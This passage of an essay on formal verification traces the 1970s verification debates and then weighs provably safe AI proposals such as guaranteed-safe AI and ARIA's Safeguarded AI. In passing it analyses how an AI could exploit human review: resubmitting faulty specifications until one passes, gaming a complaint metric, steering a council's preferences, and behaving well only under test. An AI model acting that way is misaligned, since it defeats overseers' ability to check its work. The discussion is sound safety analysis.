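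Another worry was large systems, where engineers need to combine specifications of separate parts, often in different formal languages, and update them without redoing every proof. Michael Whalen of Amazon described the grand challenge of specifying many cloud services together so that Amazon can prove properties its customers care about. Lahiri lists a related problem. Most programming changes existing code, so a specification has to capture what should change and fit with everything that shouldn't.

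Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned whether formalization is translation at all. He gave people and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones and compared how they turned loose requirements into precise ones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but committed to details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. He calls the results "specifictions". The people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning settled, and only then formalized it. Back-translation and equivalence proofs need a finished statement to compare with, and none exists at the start of a task like this one.

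## Whether the remaining judgment is beyond checking

People can compare a specification with a few right answers or a second translation, but somebody still has to decide whether it describes what anyone wanted. A sceptic can turn that leftover decision into an argument against relying on verified output:

1. Every formal check is relative to a statement.
2. Whether a statement matches what people intended is not itself a formal relation.
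3. So some human judgment always remains.
4. Nobody can verify that judgment, so an AI can exploit it.

Most of this argument dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists and philosophers began debating verification. Defenders of verification conceded more than its critics seem to have expected. The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can verify it" to "an AI can exploit it", and that step matters most for AI.

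### A proof compares two descriptions

On 5 October 1960 the radar at an American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, because the system was new, relations weren't especially tense, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a *model*, a simplified picture of the world. A proof connects the program to the model. If the designers never thought of the moon, the specification will omit it too, and the proof will still succeed.

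Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop talking about "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. His example is a program that splits a number C into two factors:

`given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C`

Someone enters 14, hoping for the factors 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. They add a condition to the specification that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications. Ruling out −1 as well would make the specification too strict, because a prime such as 7 would have no permitted answer.

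Fetzer (1988) argued more radically, in *Program verification*, that no proof could guarantee what a program on a computer will do, because the program is part of a physical process. People can reason deductively about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but he thought such reasoning could not guarantee the behavior of a physical process. He concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

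Ladkin (2019) answers this in about five lines in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that a program meets it, even a real program on real hardware, so verification is possible. But this refutation relies on a specification that requires nothing, which is the kind that worries the sceptic.

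Paulson (2025) gives a more useful reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, then test the predictions by observation, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verified programs need no testing. Fetzer's argument also concerns the gap between a program and the machine that runs it, which is a matter of the trusted base. The gap at Thule was different, because a machine that followed its program perfectly would still have identified the moon as missiles.

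The claim that every formal check is relative to a statement is hard to reject, but different programs can share a statement. "The program never reads memory outside the space reserved for it" suits both a web browser and a payroll system, so people can examine it once and use it thousands of times.

### The step from a wish to a formula

Alan Perlis, who remarked that nobody can get from the informal to the formal by formal means, also co-wrote the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) point out that a requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so there must be a transition somewhere, "and the transition itself must necessarily be informal". They thought this was self-evident and were distressed to learn that some people disputed it.

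De Millo and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't reject verification for containing an informal step, since they thought mathematics itself succeeded through informal, social work. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, who retell it, use it and sometimes find a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues objected mainly because they expected that nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody would have a good reason to believe it. They predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program.

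That prediction has failed, since seL4 and CompCert are complex real-life programs with proofs that a proof assistant can check without anyone reading them. But the paper's account of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem now describes how they come to trust a formal *statement*. They trust Mathlib's definition of a prime because many people have read it, used it and proved the expected facts about it.

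The journal printed replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who had been teaching verification for eight years, defended it but held that a correctness proof has a formal part and an informal part, and that neither is valid without the other, because "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected verified programs that still had bugs to behave like workers who "work to rule", obeying every instruction to the letter. His example is a program that sends a cheque for $0.00 because nobody explicitly ruled it out.

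In his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport compared an unverified program to a conjecture. In a later note on the letter, he complained that De Millo and colleagues had set a reasonable engineering approach against a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, though he admitted there were quite a few such supporters.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, Ladkin (1996) concedes that a correctness proof doesn't guarantee that a program does what people intend, and writes that almost everybody in software engineering, including people who work on verification, accepts this. He disagrees with Smith about whether a formal description must distort its subject. A wind-tunnel model of an aircraft is a separate object that shares only some of the aircraft's properties. But if a bowl holds five oranges, Ladkin argues, the number 5 may be a real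 feature of the bowl, and calculations about it give exact knowledge. This question doesn't arise for a system that does only mathematics, because its subject is already mathematical.

Ladkin is right that the gap between a description and its subject can be tiny. Someone who asks for a prime number almost certainly wants a prime as Mathlib defines it. But a perfectly accurate description is still unfaithful if it describes the wrong feature. "Five oranges" is exact, yet it helps only after somebody has decided to count the oranges, and a shopkeeper may want to know their weight instead.

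The one exception seems to be when an older program serves as the specification for a new one, but that only helps if the older program does what people want.

### One level up

Joshua Turner, another letter writer in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, argued that a verifier can only show that two encodings of a specification do the same thing, not that either matches the original requirement, let alone the "elusive intentions" of the people who asked for the system. He expected automatic verifiers to become a historical curiosity.

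His objection leads to a regress. Suppose a company has a heavily optimized sorting program. Someone proves that it gives the same results as insertion sort, then proves that insertion sort returns the items in order with none lost or added. At each level a person can ask whether the description matches what the company wanted, and another proof only moves the question to a higher-level description. The regress ends when somebody accepts a description without asking for another.

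Each step up to a simpler description still helps. The fast program is hard to read, insertion sort takes a few minutes, and "in order, with nothing lost or added" takes seconds. Someone still has to judge whether the description matches what was intended, but many more people can do it.

Turner thought that a specification would have to be about as long as the program. Smith gives a good counterexample, a specification for a milk round: "Make one milk delivery at each store, driving the shortest possible distance in total." A program has to find that route among 3,628,800 possible orders for ten stores, and the specification is no longer for twenty. In their response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues asked why anyone should bother with programming if writing specifications is less error-prone. In this case, programming is still necessary because the specification describes the shortest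 route without showing how to find it.

A description can also get shorter without getting easier to judge. De Millo and colleagues mention that computing the payroll of the French national railway took more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and one for downhill. A more abstract specification might be "everyone receives the agreed rate for the work they did". Its meaning still depends on the 3,000 rates, and checking them against a signed agreement would be tedious but not especially difficult. An even more abstract specification, "everyone receives fair pay", is shorter still, but the railway and its unions could argue for years about what counts as fair.

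Writing a specification at a higher level helps when it removes details of how a program works, but not when a word like "agreed" or "fair" hides decisions about what people want.

Lahiri describes a useful step of the first kind. A *class invariant* is a property that must always hold for a software component, such as a list's recorded length being equal to the number of items in it. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, so people have much less to review. But the invariant doesn't determine what each function does. For example, a list that ignored every request to add an item would still record its length correctly.

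De Millo and colleagues also argue that a proof has value only if people derived the specification and the program independently, and that in practice people change each one to fit the other. Requiring independence is too strong, because if the final specification is faithful, the guarantee holds however people arrived at it. But independent origins are evidence that the specification is faithful. When Claude added a size limit to the zlib theorem so that its proof would work, the finished proof gave no reason to think users wanted the limit.

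Miranda says he doesn't know whether machines could learn to ask the right question for people, but he suspects that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. The sceptic needs only a weaker claim. A model might predict a user's answers better than the user's colleagues could, but the user's own answer would still decide whether the prediction was right. People could therefore remain the authority on what they want while doing very little of the checking.

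Miranda also thinks that people could in principle formalize the structure of things usually considered off-limits, including love. Even if he is right, somebody would have to recognise the correct formula among the wrong ones. So some human judgment always remains, but we can't tell from the argument so far how much, or how difficult it is.

### Good reasons without a proof

Computer science rests on a match, never proved in the ordinary sense, between an informal idea and a formal definition. Mathematicians had long talked about mechanical procedures, methods that a person could follow without insight, using pencil and paper. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed exact definitions. Church's used rules for manipulating formulas, and Turing's used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time.

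The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that whatever a person can compute by a mechanical procedure, a Turing machine can compute too. A formal proof would need a formal definition of "mechanical procedure", but the thesis is itself a claim that such a definition is right. De Millo and colleagues open their paper by quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who raises the same difficulty about a definition of logical correctness. He asks how anyone could show that the definition matches his own vague feeling for what is correct, and adds that "intuition is the final authority."

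Hardly any computer scientist doubts the thesis, and for good reasons. Church's and Turing's definitions look very different, but it is a theorem that they pick out exactly the same functions. Later definitions turned out to be equivalent too. Turing also argued from what a human clerk can do. A clerk can tell apart only a limited number of symbols and take in only a few at a glance, so the clerk's work breaks down into steps simple enough for a Turing machine. In ninety years, nobody has produced an accepted counterexample.

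The agreement between Church and Turing is much better support than agreement between two translations by the same language model. They started from different ideas, so there was less reason to expect them to make the same mistake.

To exploit an error in the Church-Turing thesis, an AI would have to find a mechanical procedure that no Turing machine can carry out. If no such procedure exists, the AI has nothing to exploit, even though the thesis can't be proved.

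Conversely, people can formally state what it means for a proof checker to follow its rules, yet bugs in checkers allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to pass. So whether people could in principle prove something is a poor guide to whether an AI can exploit it.

An AI can exploit a judgment only if the judgment is wrong somewhere, the AI reaches the error, and people miss it until it's too late. The second condition depends heavily on whether the AI can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of faulty specifications. If somebody else writes a single specification that can't be changed afterward, and it is faulty, it has a 2% chance of passing review. If an AI can keep submitting faulty specifications until one passes, its chance of success is better than even after 35 attempts and about 87% after 100. This assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent and that nobody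 gets suspicious after the first few dozen attempts. An AI that learned which faults the reviewer tends to miss would need fewer attempts.

The thesis is also an unusually favourable case, because it is a single claim that everyone in the field relies on and it has been scrutinised for ninety years. A payroll specification may get a few weeks of review from people who also have other work.

### From one line to several thousand

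Whether the remaining judgment is safe to rely on therefore depends on how large it is, how often people have to repeat it, when they discover mistakes, and who can make the judgment.

| What people must judge | Size | How often they judge afresh | When a mistake would show | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem | One line, using old definitions | Hardly ever | On reading it | Most mathematicians who know Lean |
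| The specification of seL4 | Probably thousands of lines | When the kernel's behaviour changes | In tests, or when other software fails | A small group of specialists |
| The specification of a payroll system | Possibly thousands of rules and rates | When contracts or laws change | Often on payday | Payroll staff and lawyers |
| Whether a research plan is safe | Nobody knows | For each plan | Perhaps only after harm | Experts, who may disagree |

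Fermat's Last Theorem does well on every count, and people settled the statement before the agents started work. The operating system kernel seL4 is a harder case. Isabelle can check the proof, but the specification has to describe everything the kernel does for other programs. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, so even a specification half as long would be more than 4,000 lines, and judging it requires understanding both operating systems and Isabelle.

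Paulson asked his colleague Gerwin Klein what the seL4 developers still test. Klein listed the proof's assumptions, kernel configurations that the proof doesn't cover, speed and other timing behavior, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface, the set of operations it offers to other programs, "is what was intended".

That last kind of test checks the specification, since the proof already covers the code. People with one of the most thorough proofs in software evidently consider the question of intent unsettled but not hopeless. They write down what they expect, test it, and revise. Programmers who build on the same kernel can also report surprises.

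Testing has limits here that it doesn't have with ordinary machines. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Using a system gives good evidence that it lacks mistakes that come up in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence that it lacks rare ones that someone could trigger on purpose.

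Payroll specifications change more often, but their mistakes are easier to see. Richard Hill, who worked on business software, wrote in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* that users invariably find specification errors very quickly, though repairs are often exceedingly expensive. He cited a survey of 69 organizations, which spent on average 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing software. Of that time, 40% went to enhancements for users and 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. The larger share for enhancements may partly reflect mistakes in specifications, but some of the enhancements must have met new needs that nobody could have specified earlier.

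"Invariably" is too strong in any case. Employees will notice if their pay is short, but they may be slower to report being paid too much. If developers rewarded an AI for reducing payroll complaints, it could do well by overpaying people slightly.

Another worry is the loss of expertise. Livshits, in the essay from Imperial College London, observes that people who write code by hand work out a specification in their heads as they go. Someone programming a payroll system, for example, has to stop at each case that nobody has decided how to handle. If an AI writes the program, nobody may have to think about those cases until they review a specification that already contains the answers.

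### When nobody has settled what they want

Smith suggests a way to order work by how far people can specify it. Following the computer scientist Terry Winograd, he calls an area "systematic" if its objects and the relations between them are clear and regular. Warehouse stock and the paths of aircraft approaching an airport are fairly systematic, but teaching and negotiation aren't. Phone companies can model their lines and predict how many people will call, but they can't model what people will say to each other.

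De Millo and colleagues instead draw a distinction in kind between algorithms, whose specifications are tidy and may last for centuries, and real-world systems, whose specifications are huge and can change daily. The seL4 kernel doesn't fit this division, because it is a real-world system with a specification stable enough to support a proof. Smith's ordering fits it better, since a kernel deals mostly with regular objects such as blocks of memory, even though there are many of them.

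Questions like what makes a good public policy are near the far end of Smith's ordering. Suppose a city wants safer roads, and its council specifies fewer road deaths per year. A policy that frightened people out of walking and cycling might meet that target. The council could add a condition about how many people walk and cycle, but some councillors may care more about journey times and others about noise or cost. They can vote on a compromise, and a machine could then check a policy against it. But no formula can be faithful to what the whole council wants if its members want different things.

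Smith describes how this can happen down a chain of command. The public wants peace. The president takes that to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. Weapons designers ask for systems that monitor radar, and eventually a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. That program could be provably correct, but Smith asks whose intent should decide whether it is *right*, and we can't settle that with a proof about voltages.

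People can specify parts of a research plan, such as its budget or which experiments need approval. Ladkin notes that even a system that depends on people can have a rigorous specification of the form "if the operators follow their instructions, then the system has certain properties." He cites formal specifications of parts of the Airbus A320 crew manual as an example of specifying what people should do. Guaranteeing that people follow the instructions is harder.

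But a plan can meet all of these conditions and still be unsafe in a way nobody thought to rule out. Smith uses a contract for a refrigerator to show how much people leave unstated, even for something much simpler. The refrigerator must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A suitably cold plastic bag might qualify, and so might a refrigerator that shoots out projectiles when someone opens the door. Manufacturers don't deliver such things, because they know what refrigerators are for. Researchers have much less shared experience to draw on when a plan is for work nobody has done before.

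People may also find out what they want only by looking at the options. If an AI draws up three road plans for the council and none includes lower speed limits, the councillors may sincerely come to prefer one of the three. Back-translation would find nothing wrong, because nobody has misread a specification. But the AI has influenced the preference that the councillors would use to judge its work. That could happen by accident, but an AI rewarded for getting its plans approved would have a reason to do it deliberately.

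Experience can't always correct the mistake later. Smith was writing about the American plan for a space-based missile defence system, which he expected to need at least ten million lines of code. He pointed out that, with luck, the system would never have a real test. Simulation wouldn't replace a real test, because it tests a program against the designers' own model, and designers who forgot the moon would leave it out of the simulation too. At Thule, people had time to doubt the computer, and Smith suggested looking for ways to slow weapons systems down.

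The argument shows that proof can't remove human judgment, but not that an AI can exploit every such judgment. It probably can't when the specification is a short statement in well-established terms, fixed before the AI starts. For a large specification that keeps changing, exploitation is a real danger if the AI can propose the changes or keep trying to get one approved. The sceptic is closest to right about work such as policy and research planning, where people disagree or are still making up their minds and may not discover a mistake until it's too late to undo it.

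## Proposals for provably safe AI and the specifications they need

Some researchers hope to prove that even an AI system far more capable than people won't cause a catastrophe. Their specifications would have to cover what the system is allowed to do in the world. People find it hardest to state what they want in this kind of specification, and they may discover a mistake too late.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the idea. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned about losing control of AI. The paper starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A deceptive system might also behave well only when it detects a test. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter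 of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should express the risks a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

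Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug once an hour, and simple code caps each dose at 2 units. The specification is that the patient's body never holds more than 10 units. The world model is that the body keeps between 50% and 80% of the drug from one hour to the next. If the body holds at most 10 units after one dose, it holds at most 8 an hour later, and at most 10 after the next dose. The body starts with none, so it never holds more than 10.

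The proof uses only the cap and the world model, so the AI that chooses the doses could be a neural network that nobody understands. That is a large part of the attraction. In the paper's formal definition, each part is a function:

`policy: past observations and actions → probabilities for the next action`

`world model: a state and an action → a set of probability distributions over what happens next`

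`specification: a policy and a world model → a number from 0 to 1`

`verifier: a policy and a world model → an estimate of that number`

The policy is the AI's behaviour, and the system qualifies if the verifier's estimate falls in a permitted range. The world model returns a *set* of distributions because people often don't know the exact probabilities. For example, the proof covers both a patient who keeps 80% of the drug and one who keeps 50%, so nobody has to say how likely each case is.

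A safety specification also differs from an open-ended goal because a system can fully satisfy it. A system told to make as much money as possible can always try for more, but a pump can fully satisfy a 10-unit limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to have such an upper limit so that the system has no reason to do more once it has met them.

### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it.

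| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Tests with randomized details |
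| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to physical states | Automated search for failing inputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
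| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known measure of what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture would count as level 9, since a computer can check every step but the proof is far too long for people to read. Verifying a mathematical theorem doesn't require a world model.

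Level 7 would give the most safety if it succeeded, but the scale leaves out the chance of getting the specification wrong, which an engineer choosing between levels has to consider. An attempt at level 7 isn't necessarily safer than an attempt at level 3, because people are far more likely to write a faithful specification for a login screen than for everything humanity wants.

People can also mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a much looser one of the pedestrians around it.

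### Where the specifications would come from

For narrow systems, engineers already write specifications by hand, for example that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay within a safe region. They can sometimes specify how a whole system must behave even when they can't specify its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can still specify that a car must keep its distance from people and objects.

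Dalrymple and colleagues discuss learning specifications from data as an alternative. A program could observe people's choices and infer a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes by how much people want them. But many formulas fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always walks to work by the river may like the view or want to avoid traffic, and the best route for them when the river path floods depends on which it is. People also usually can't read a learned formula, so they can't audit it.

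Another option is a deliberately cautious specification that is sufficient for safety but also rules out much safe behaviour. For example, it could require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This avoids having to define every harm, though an AI with no influence at all would be of little use.

Finally, AI could suggest specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates differ, much as TiCoder does with small programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to get easier as AI improves. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach.

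### Hardware that refuses to run without a proof

The three-part framework leaves open who would require the guarantees. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the requirement into machines. They start with *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. A computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend this to *provably compliant hardware*, such as an AI chip that runs only programs that have a suitable proof.

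A *provable contract* would do the same for physical actions. Secure hardware would check that an action meets a formal rule before a drone, robot or factory carried it out. A *provable meta-contract* would govern changes to the contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. The AI that designs molecules wouldn't produce a design without a proof that it is safe for people. The chips wouldn't run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesis machines wouldn't fill orders that lack a proof, and the drones for spreading the virus wouldn't take off. They want society to secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the supply of AI chips.

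Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI would write the programs and the proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. They expect most of the programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify. AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool examined a network that had learned to add and produced Python code for the same task. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

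Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the "only path" to controllable AI. Their argument relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

This works for a computer with a complete formal description. It's weaker for a computer in the world, because the missing proof may only mean that the description leaves something out. If the pump's world model allowed the body to keep all of the drug, there would be no proof of the 10-unit limit, even if no real patient's body does that. A proof can also exist despite a real danger if the description omits that danger, as the Thule designers omitted the moon.

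In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to leave specifications to people. They thought the hard steps were writing code to meet a specification and proving that it does. Models have since become much better at both of those steps, at least for ordinary programs and mathematics.

### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), lists "guaranteed safety by design" among the ways to build trustworthy systems. It also covers formal verification as a way to assess them, along with trying to break them and studying their internal workings.

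The report distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether the builders met the specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. It treats validation as a separate research problem. It calls people's disagreements about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but says that voting and similar procedures can manage them.

The participants were cautious about proof, writing that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, but that further work might lead to useful methods. Tegmark helped coordinate the writing and Dalrymple contributed to it, so the inclusion of their approach is only weak evidence of wider support. Their involvement also gives the caveat about current methods more weight.

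### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple led it at first. Under the original plan, researchers would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates, machine-learning teams would train AI to use these tools, and others would apply the results in industry. ARIA hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

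The work began in mid-2024. In 2025, ARIA stopped the selection of a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview, it explained that the programme's leaders now expected many of the AI abilities they needed to arrive soon without their help, and that they would probably have chosen no team anyway (ARIA, 2025).

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for machine learning went to tools instead. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

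The tools are for fleets of AI agents that build models and proofs far larger than people could manage. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. One strand of the work therefore aims to help people say what they want, see edge cases and find hidden assumptions. Six teams from economics, law, philosophy and other fields are working on another strand, studying how specifications can reflect the values of the people they affect, including when those people disagree.

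Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme as evidence that verified systems can withstand attack. Its formally verified components, including seL4, held up when specialists tried to break into real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The May plan reports no comparable demonstration from Safeguarded AI. So far, Safeguarded AI has mostly produced theory, such as the work on languages for models and specifications listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, and tools that are still in development.

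ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The first round of a further call for proposals closed on 31 October 2026, and ARIA planned to notify applicants on 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027, so it's too early to say whether the tools work at the scale Ammann wants.

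The change of plan fits developments elsewhere, as provers improved quickly without special funding. The programme moved its effort to what better provers don't supply. It also shifted its focus from a general gatekeeper for powerful AI to software, where people have the most practice writing specifications.

### A DNA synthesis machine

Laboratories use DNA synthesis machines to make DNA to order. The machines are useful in medicine and research, but someone could try to use one to make something dangerous. Both proposals use them as an example, and so do the critics. Calling a machine "provably safe" could mean several things.

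In the narrow version, people draw up a list of forbidden products and prove that the machine's control program never makes one:

`if the machine makes a sequence, the sequence matches nothing on the list`

A machine that never makes anything meets this specification, so its owners would want a second condition:

`if a customer orders a sequence that matches nothing on the list, the machine makes it`

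The second condition would need exceptions for power cuts and empty tanks, but current methods can handle both. If the theorem holds for every possible list, people can update the list without a new proof. They then have to control who can change it, because a machine with an empty list would satisfy the theorem while refusing nothing. A provable meta-contract could require several approvals for each change.

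Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a proof about the program cannot show that something is missing from it. They also have to decide how similar a sequence must be to an entry to count as a match. If the rule is too narrow, the machine may accept a dangerous variant, and if it is too broad, the machine will refuse harmless research. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people can split some harmful tasks into parts that look harmless individually, so a specification that covers only single orders may be too weak.

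Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much more ambitious version, in which an AI would verify for any sequence that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". This requires a world model that relates a molecule's structure to disease, rather than a list, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the only precise way to predict how a new virus would affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, the most researchers could simulate was 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

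A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man, correctly noting that Dalrymple and colleagues propose synthesizers that can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires no such simulation. But the same paper also contains a more ambitious version, which Dickson describes accurately. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his feedback, says that such proposals would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

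Dickson goes too far in treating a full simulation as the only alternative to a guess. Designers could restrict a machine to products that experts have already approved. Nobody would then need a formal model of what an unfamiliar sequence might do, because the machine would not make it. This would stop much legitimate research, which often aims to make something new, and the experts could still approve something dangerous by mistake. Still, people who are willing to give up some of a machine's uses can often avoid a hard scientific question by narrowing what the machine is allowed to do.

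### Defining harm

A specification that lists forbidden products doesn't have to define harm in general. But a general-purpose AI system would do too many different things for a list to cover, so its specification might have to use the word "harm".

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, and people choose a default score for what someone could normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

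Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.5, when another would have left them at 0.9. If the default is 0.7, the recommendation caused harm. If the default is 0.4, because most people with the disease do badly, it didn't, although the patient lost just as much. The logic is the same in both cases, but the verdict depends on the default, which somebody had to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition in a complex world would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

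Scores also become harder to assign when people disagree about what is good for them, or when an action helps one person and hurts another. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it is presented out of context, so a specification that forbids false images would still allow it. The specification's creators would also have to know where a chatbot's answer might end up, since a user could post it online or put it in a speech.

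Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people don't have to define harm before they start. Better security for computers and infrastructure would make AI safer and needs only narrow specifications. That is a good reason to begin, but it doesn't show how to reach their larger goal. They also propose an AI that "never lies" and never invents a biological weapon, which requires definitions of lying and of such a weapon.

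Collective review is a better reply for the larger goal. A written specification lets regulators and the public see a developer's choices, such as the default of 0.7, and object to them. In a network trained on people's ratings, similar choices are spread across millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Like an election, review can produce a decision that people accept as legitimate even though they still disagree.

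AI could help reviewers by finding cases they hadn't considered. For example, a model might show that under one definition a doctor harms every patient who could have had a better treatment, and reviewers could then decide whether they want that result. But if reviewers rely on the AI to choose the cases, it can influence their decision by leaving some out. Ammann lists this kind of dependence as an open question, because the benefit of AI help depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. Using several unrelated models and letting people add their own cases would reduce this danger but not remove it.

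### When the world model is wrong

Even with a perfect specification, a proof gives a false guarantee if the world model is badly wrong. Dickson thinks the models can't be good enough for most serious threats, because people would need to know the rules by which bodies, minds and societies work and measure their present state in detail. In 2024, after years of effort, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

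Dickson's comparison with engineering is more persuasive than the figures about brains. The team that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars verified properties of its software but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. If so, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which is valuable but doesn't guarantee a safe landing.

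The pump's guarantee can lapse even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof assumes that a patient keeps at most 80% of the drug each hour. A patient with failing kidneys might keep 90%. If the pump gives this patient 2 units every hour, the amount in the body passes the 10-unit limit at the seventh dose and approaches 20 units.

One reply is to use a more cautious model. If it allows for the body keeping up to 90%, the pump can give only 1 unit an hour, since 90% of 10 is 9. The guarantee now covers the patient with failing kidneys, but someone who keeps only 50% levels off at 2 units instead of 4, which may be too little to help them. Modellers can also allow for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. A self-driving car that allowed for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment would be very safe but might hardly move.

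Another reply is to let the guarantee be a probability. Suppose the AI provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give this bound:

`probability of meeting the specification in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ`

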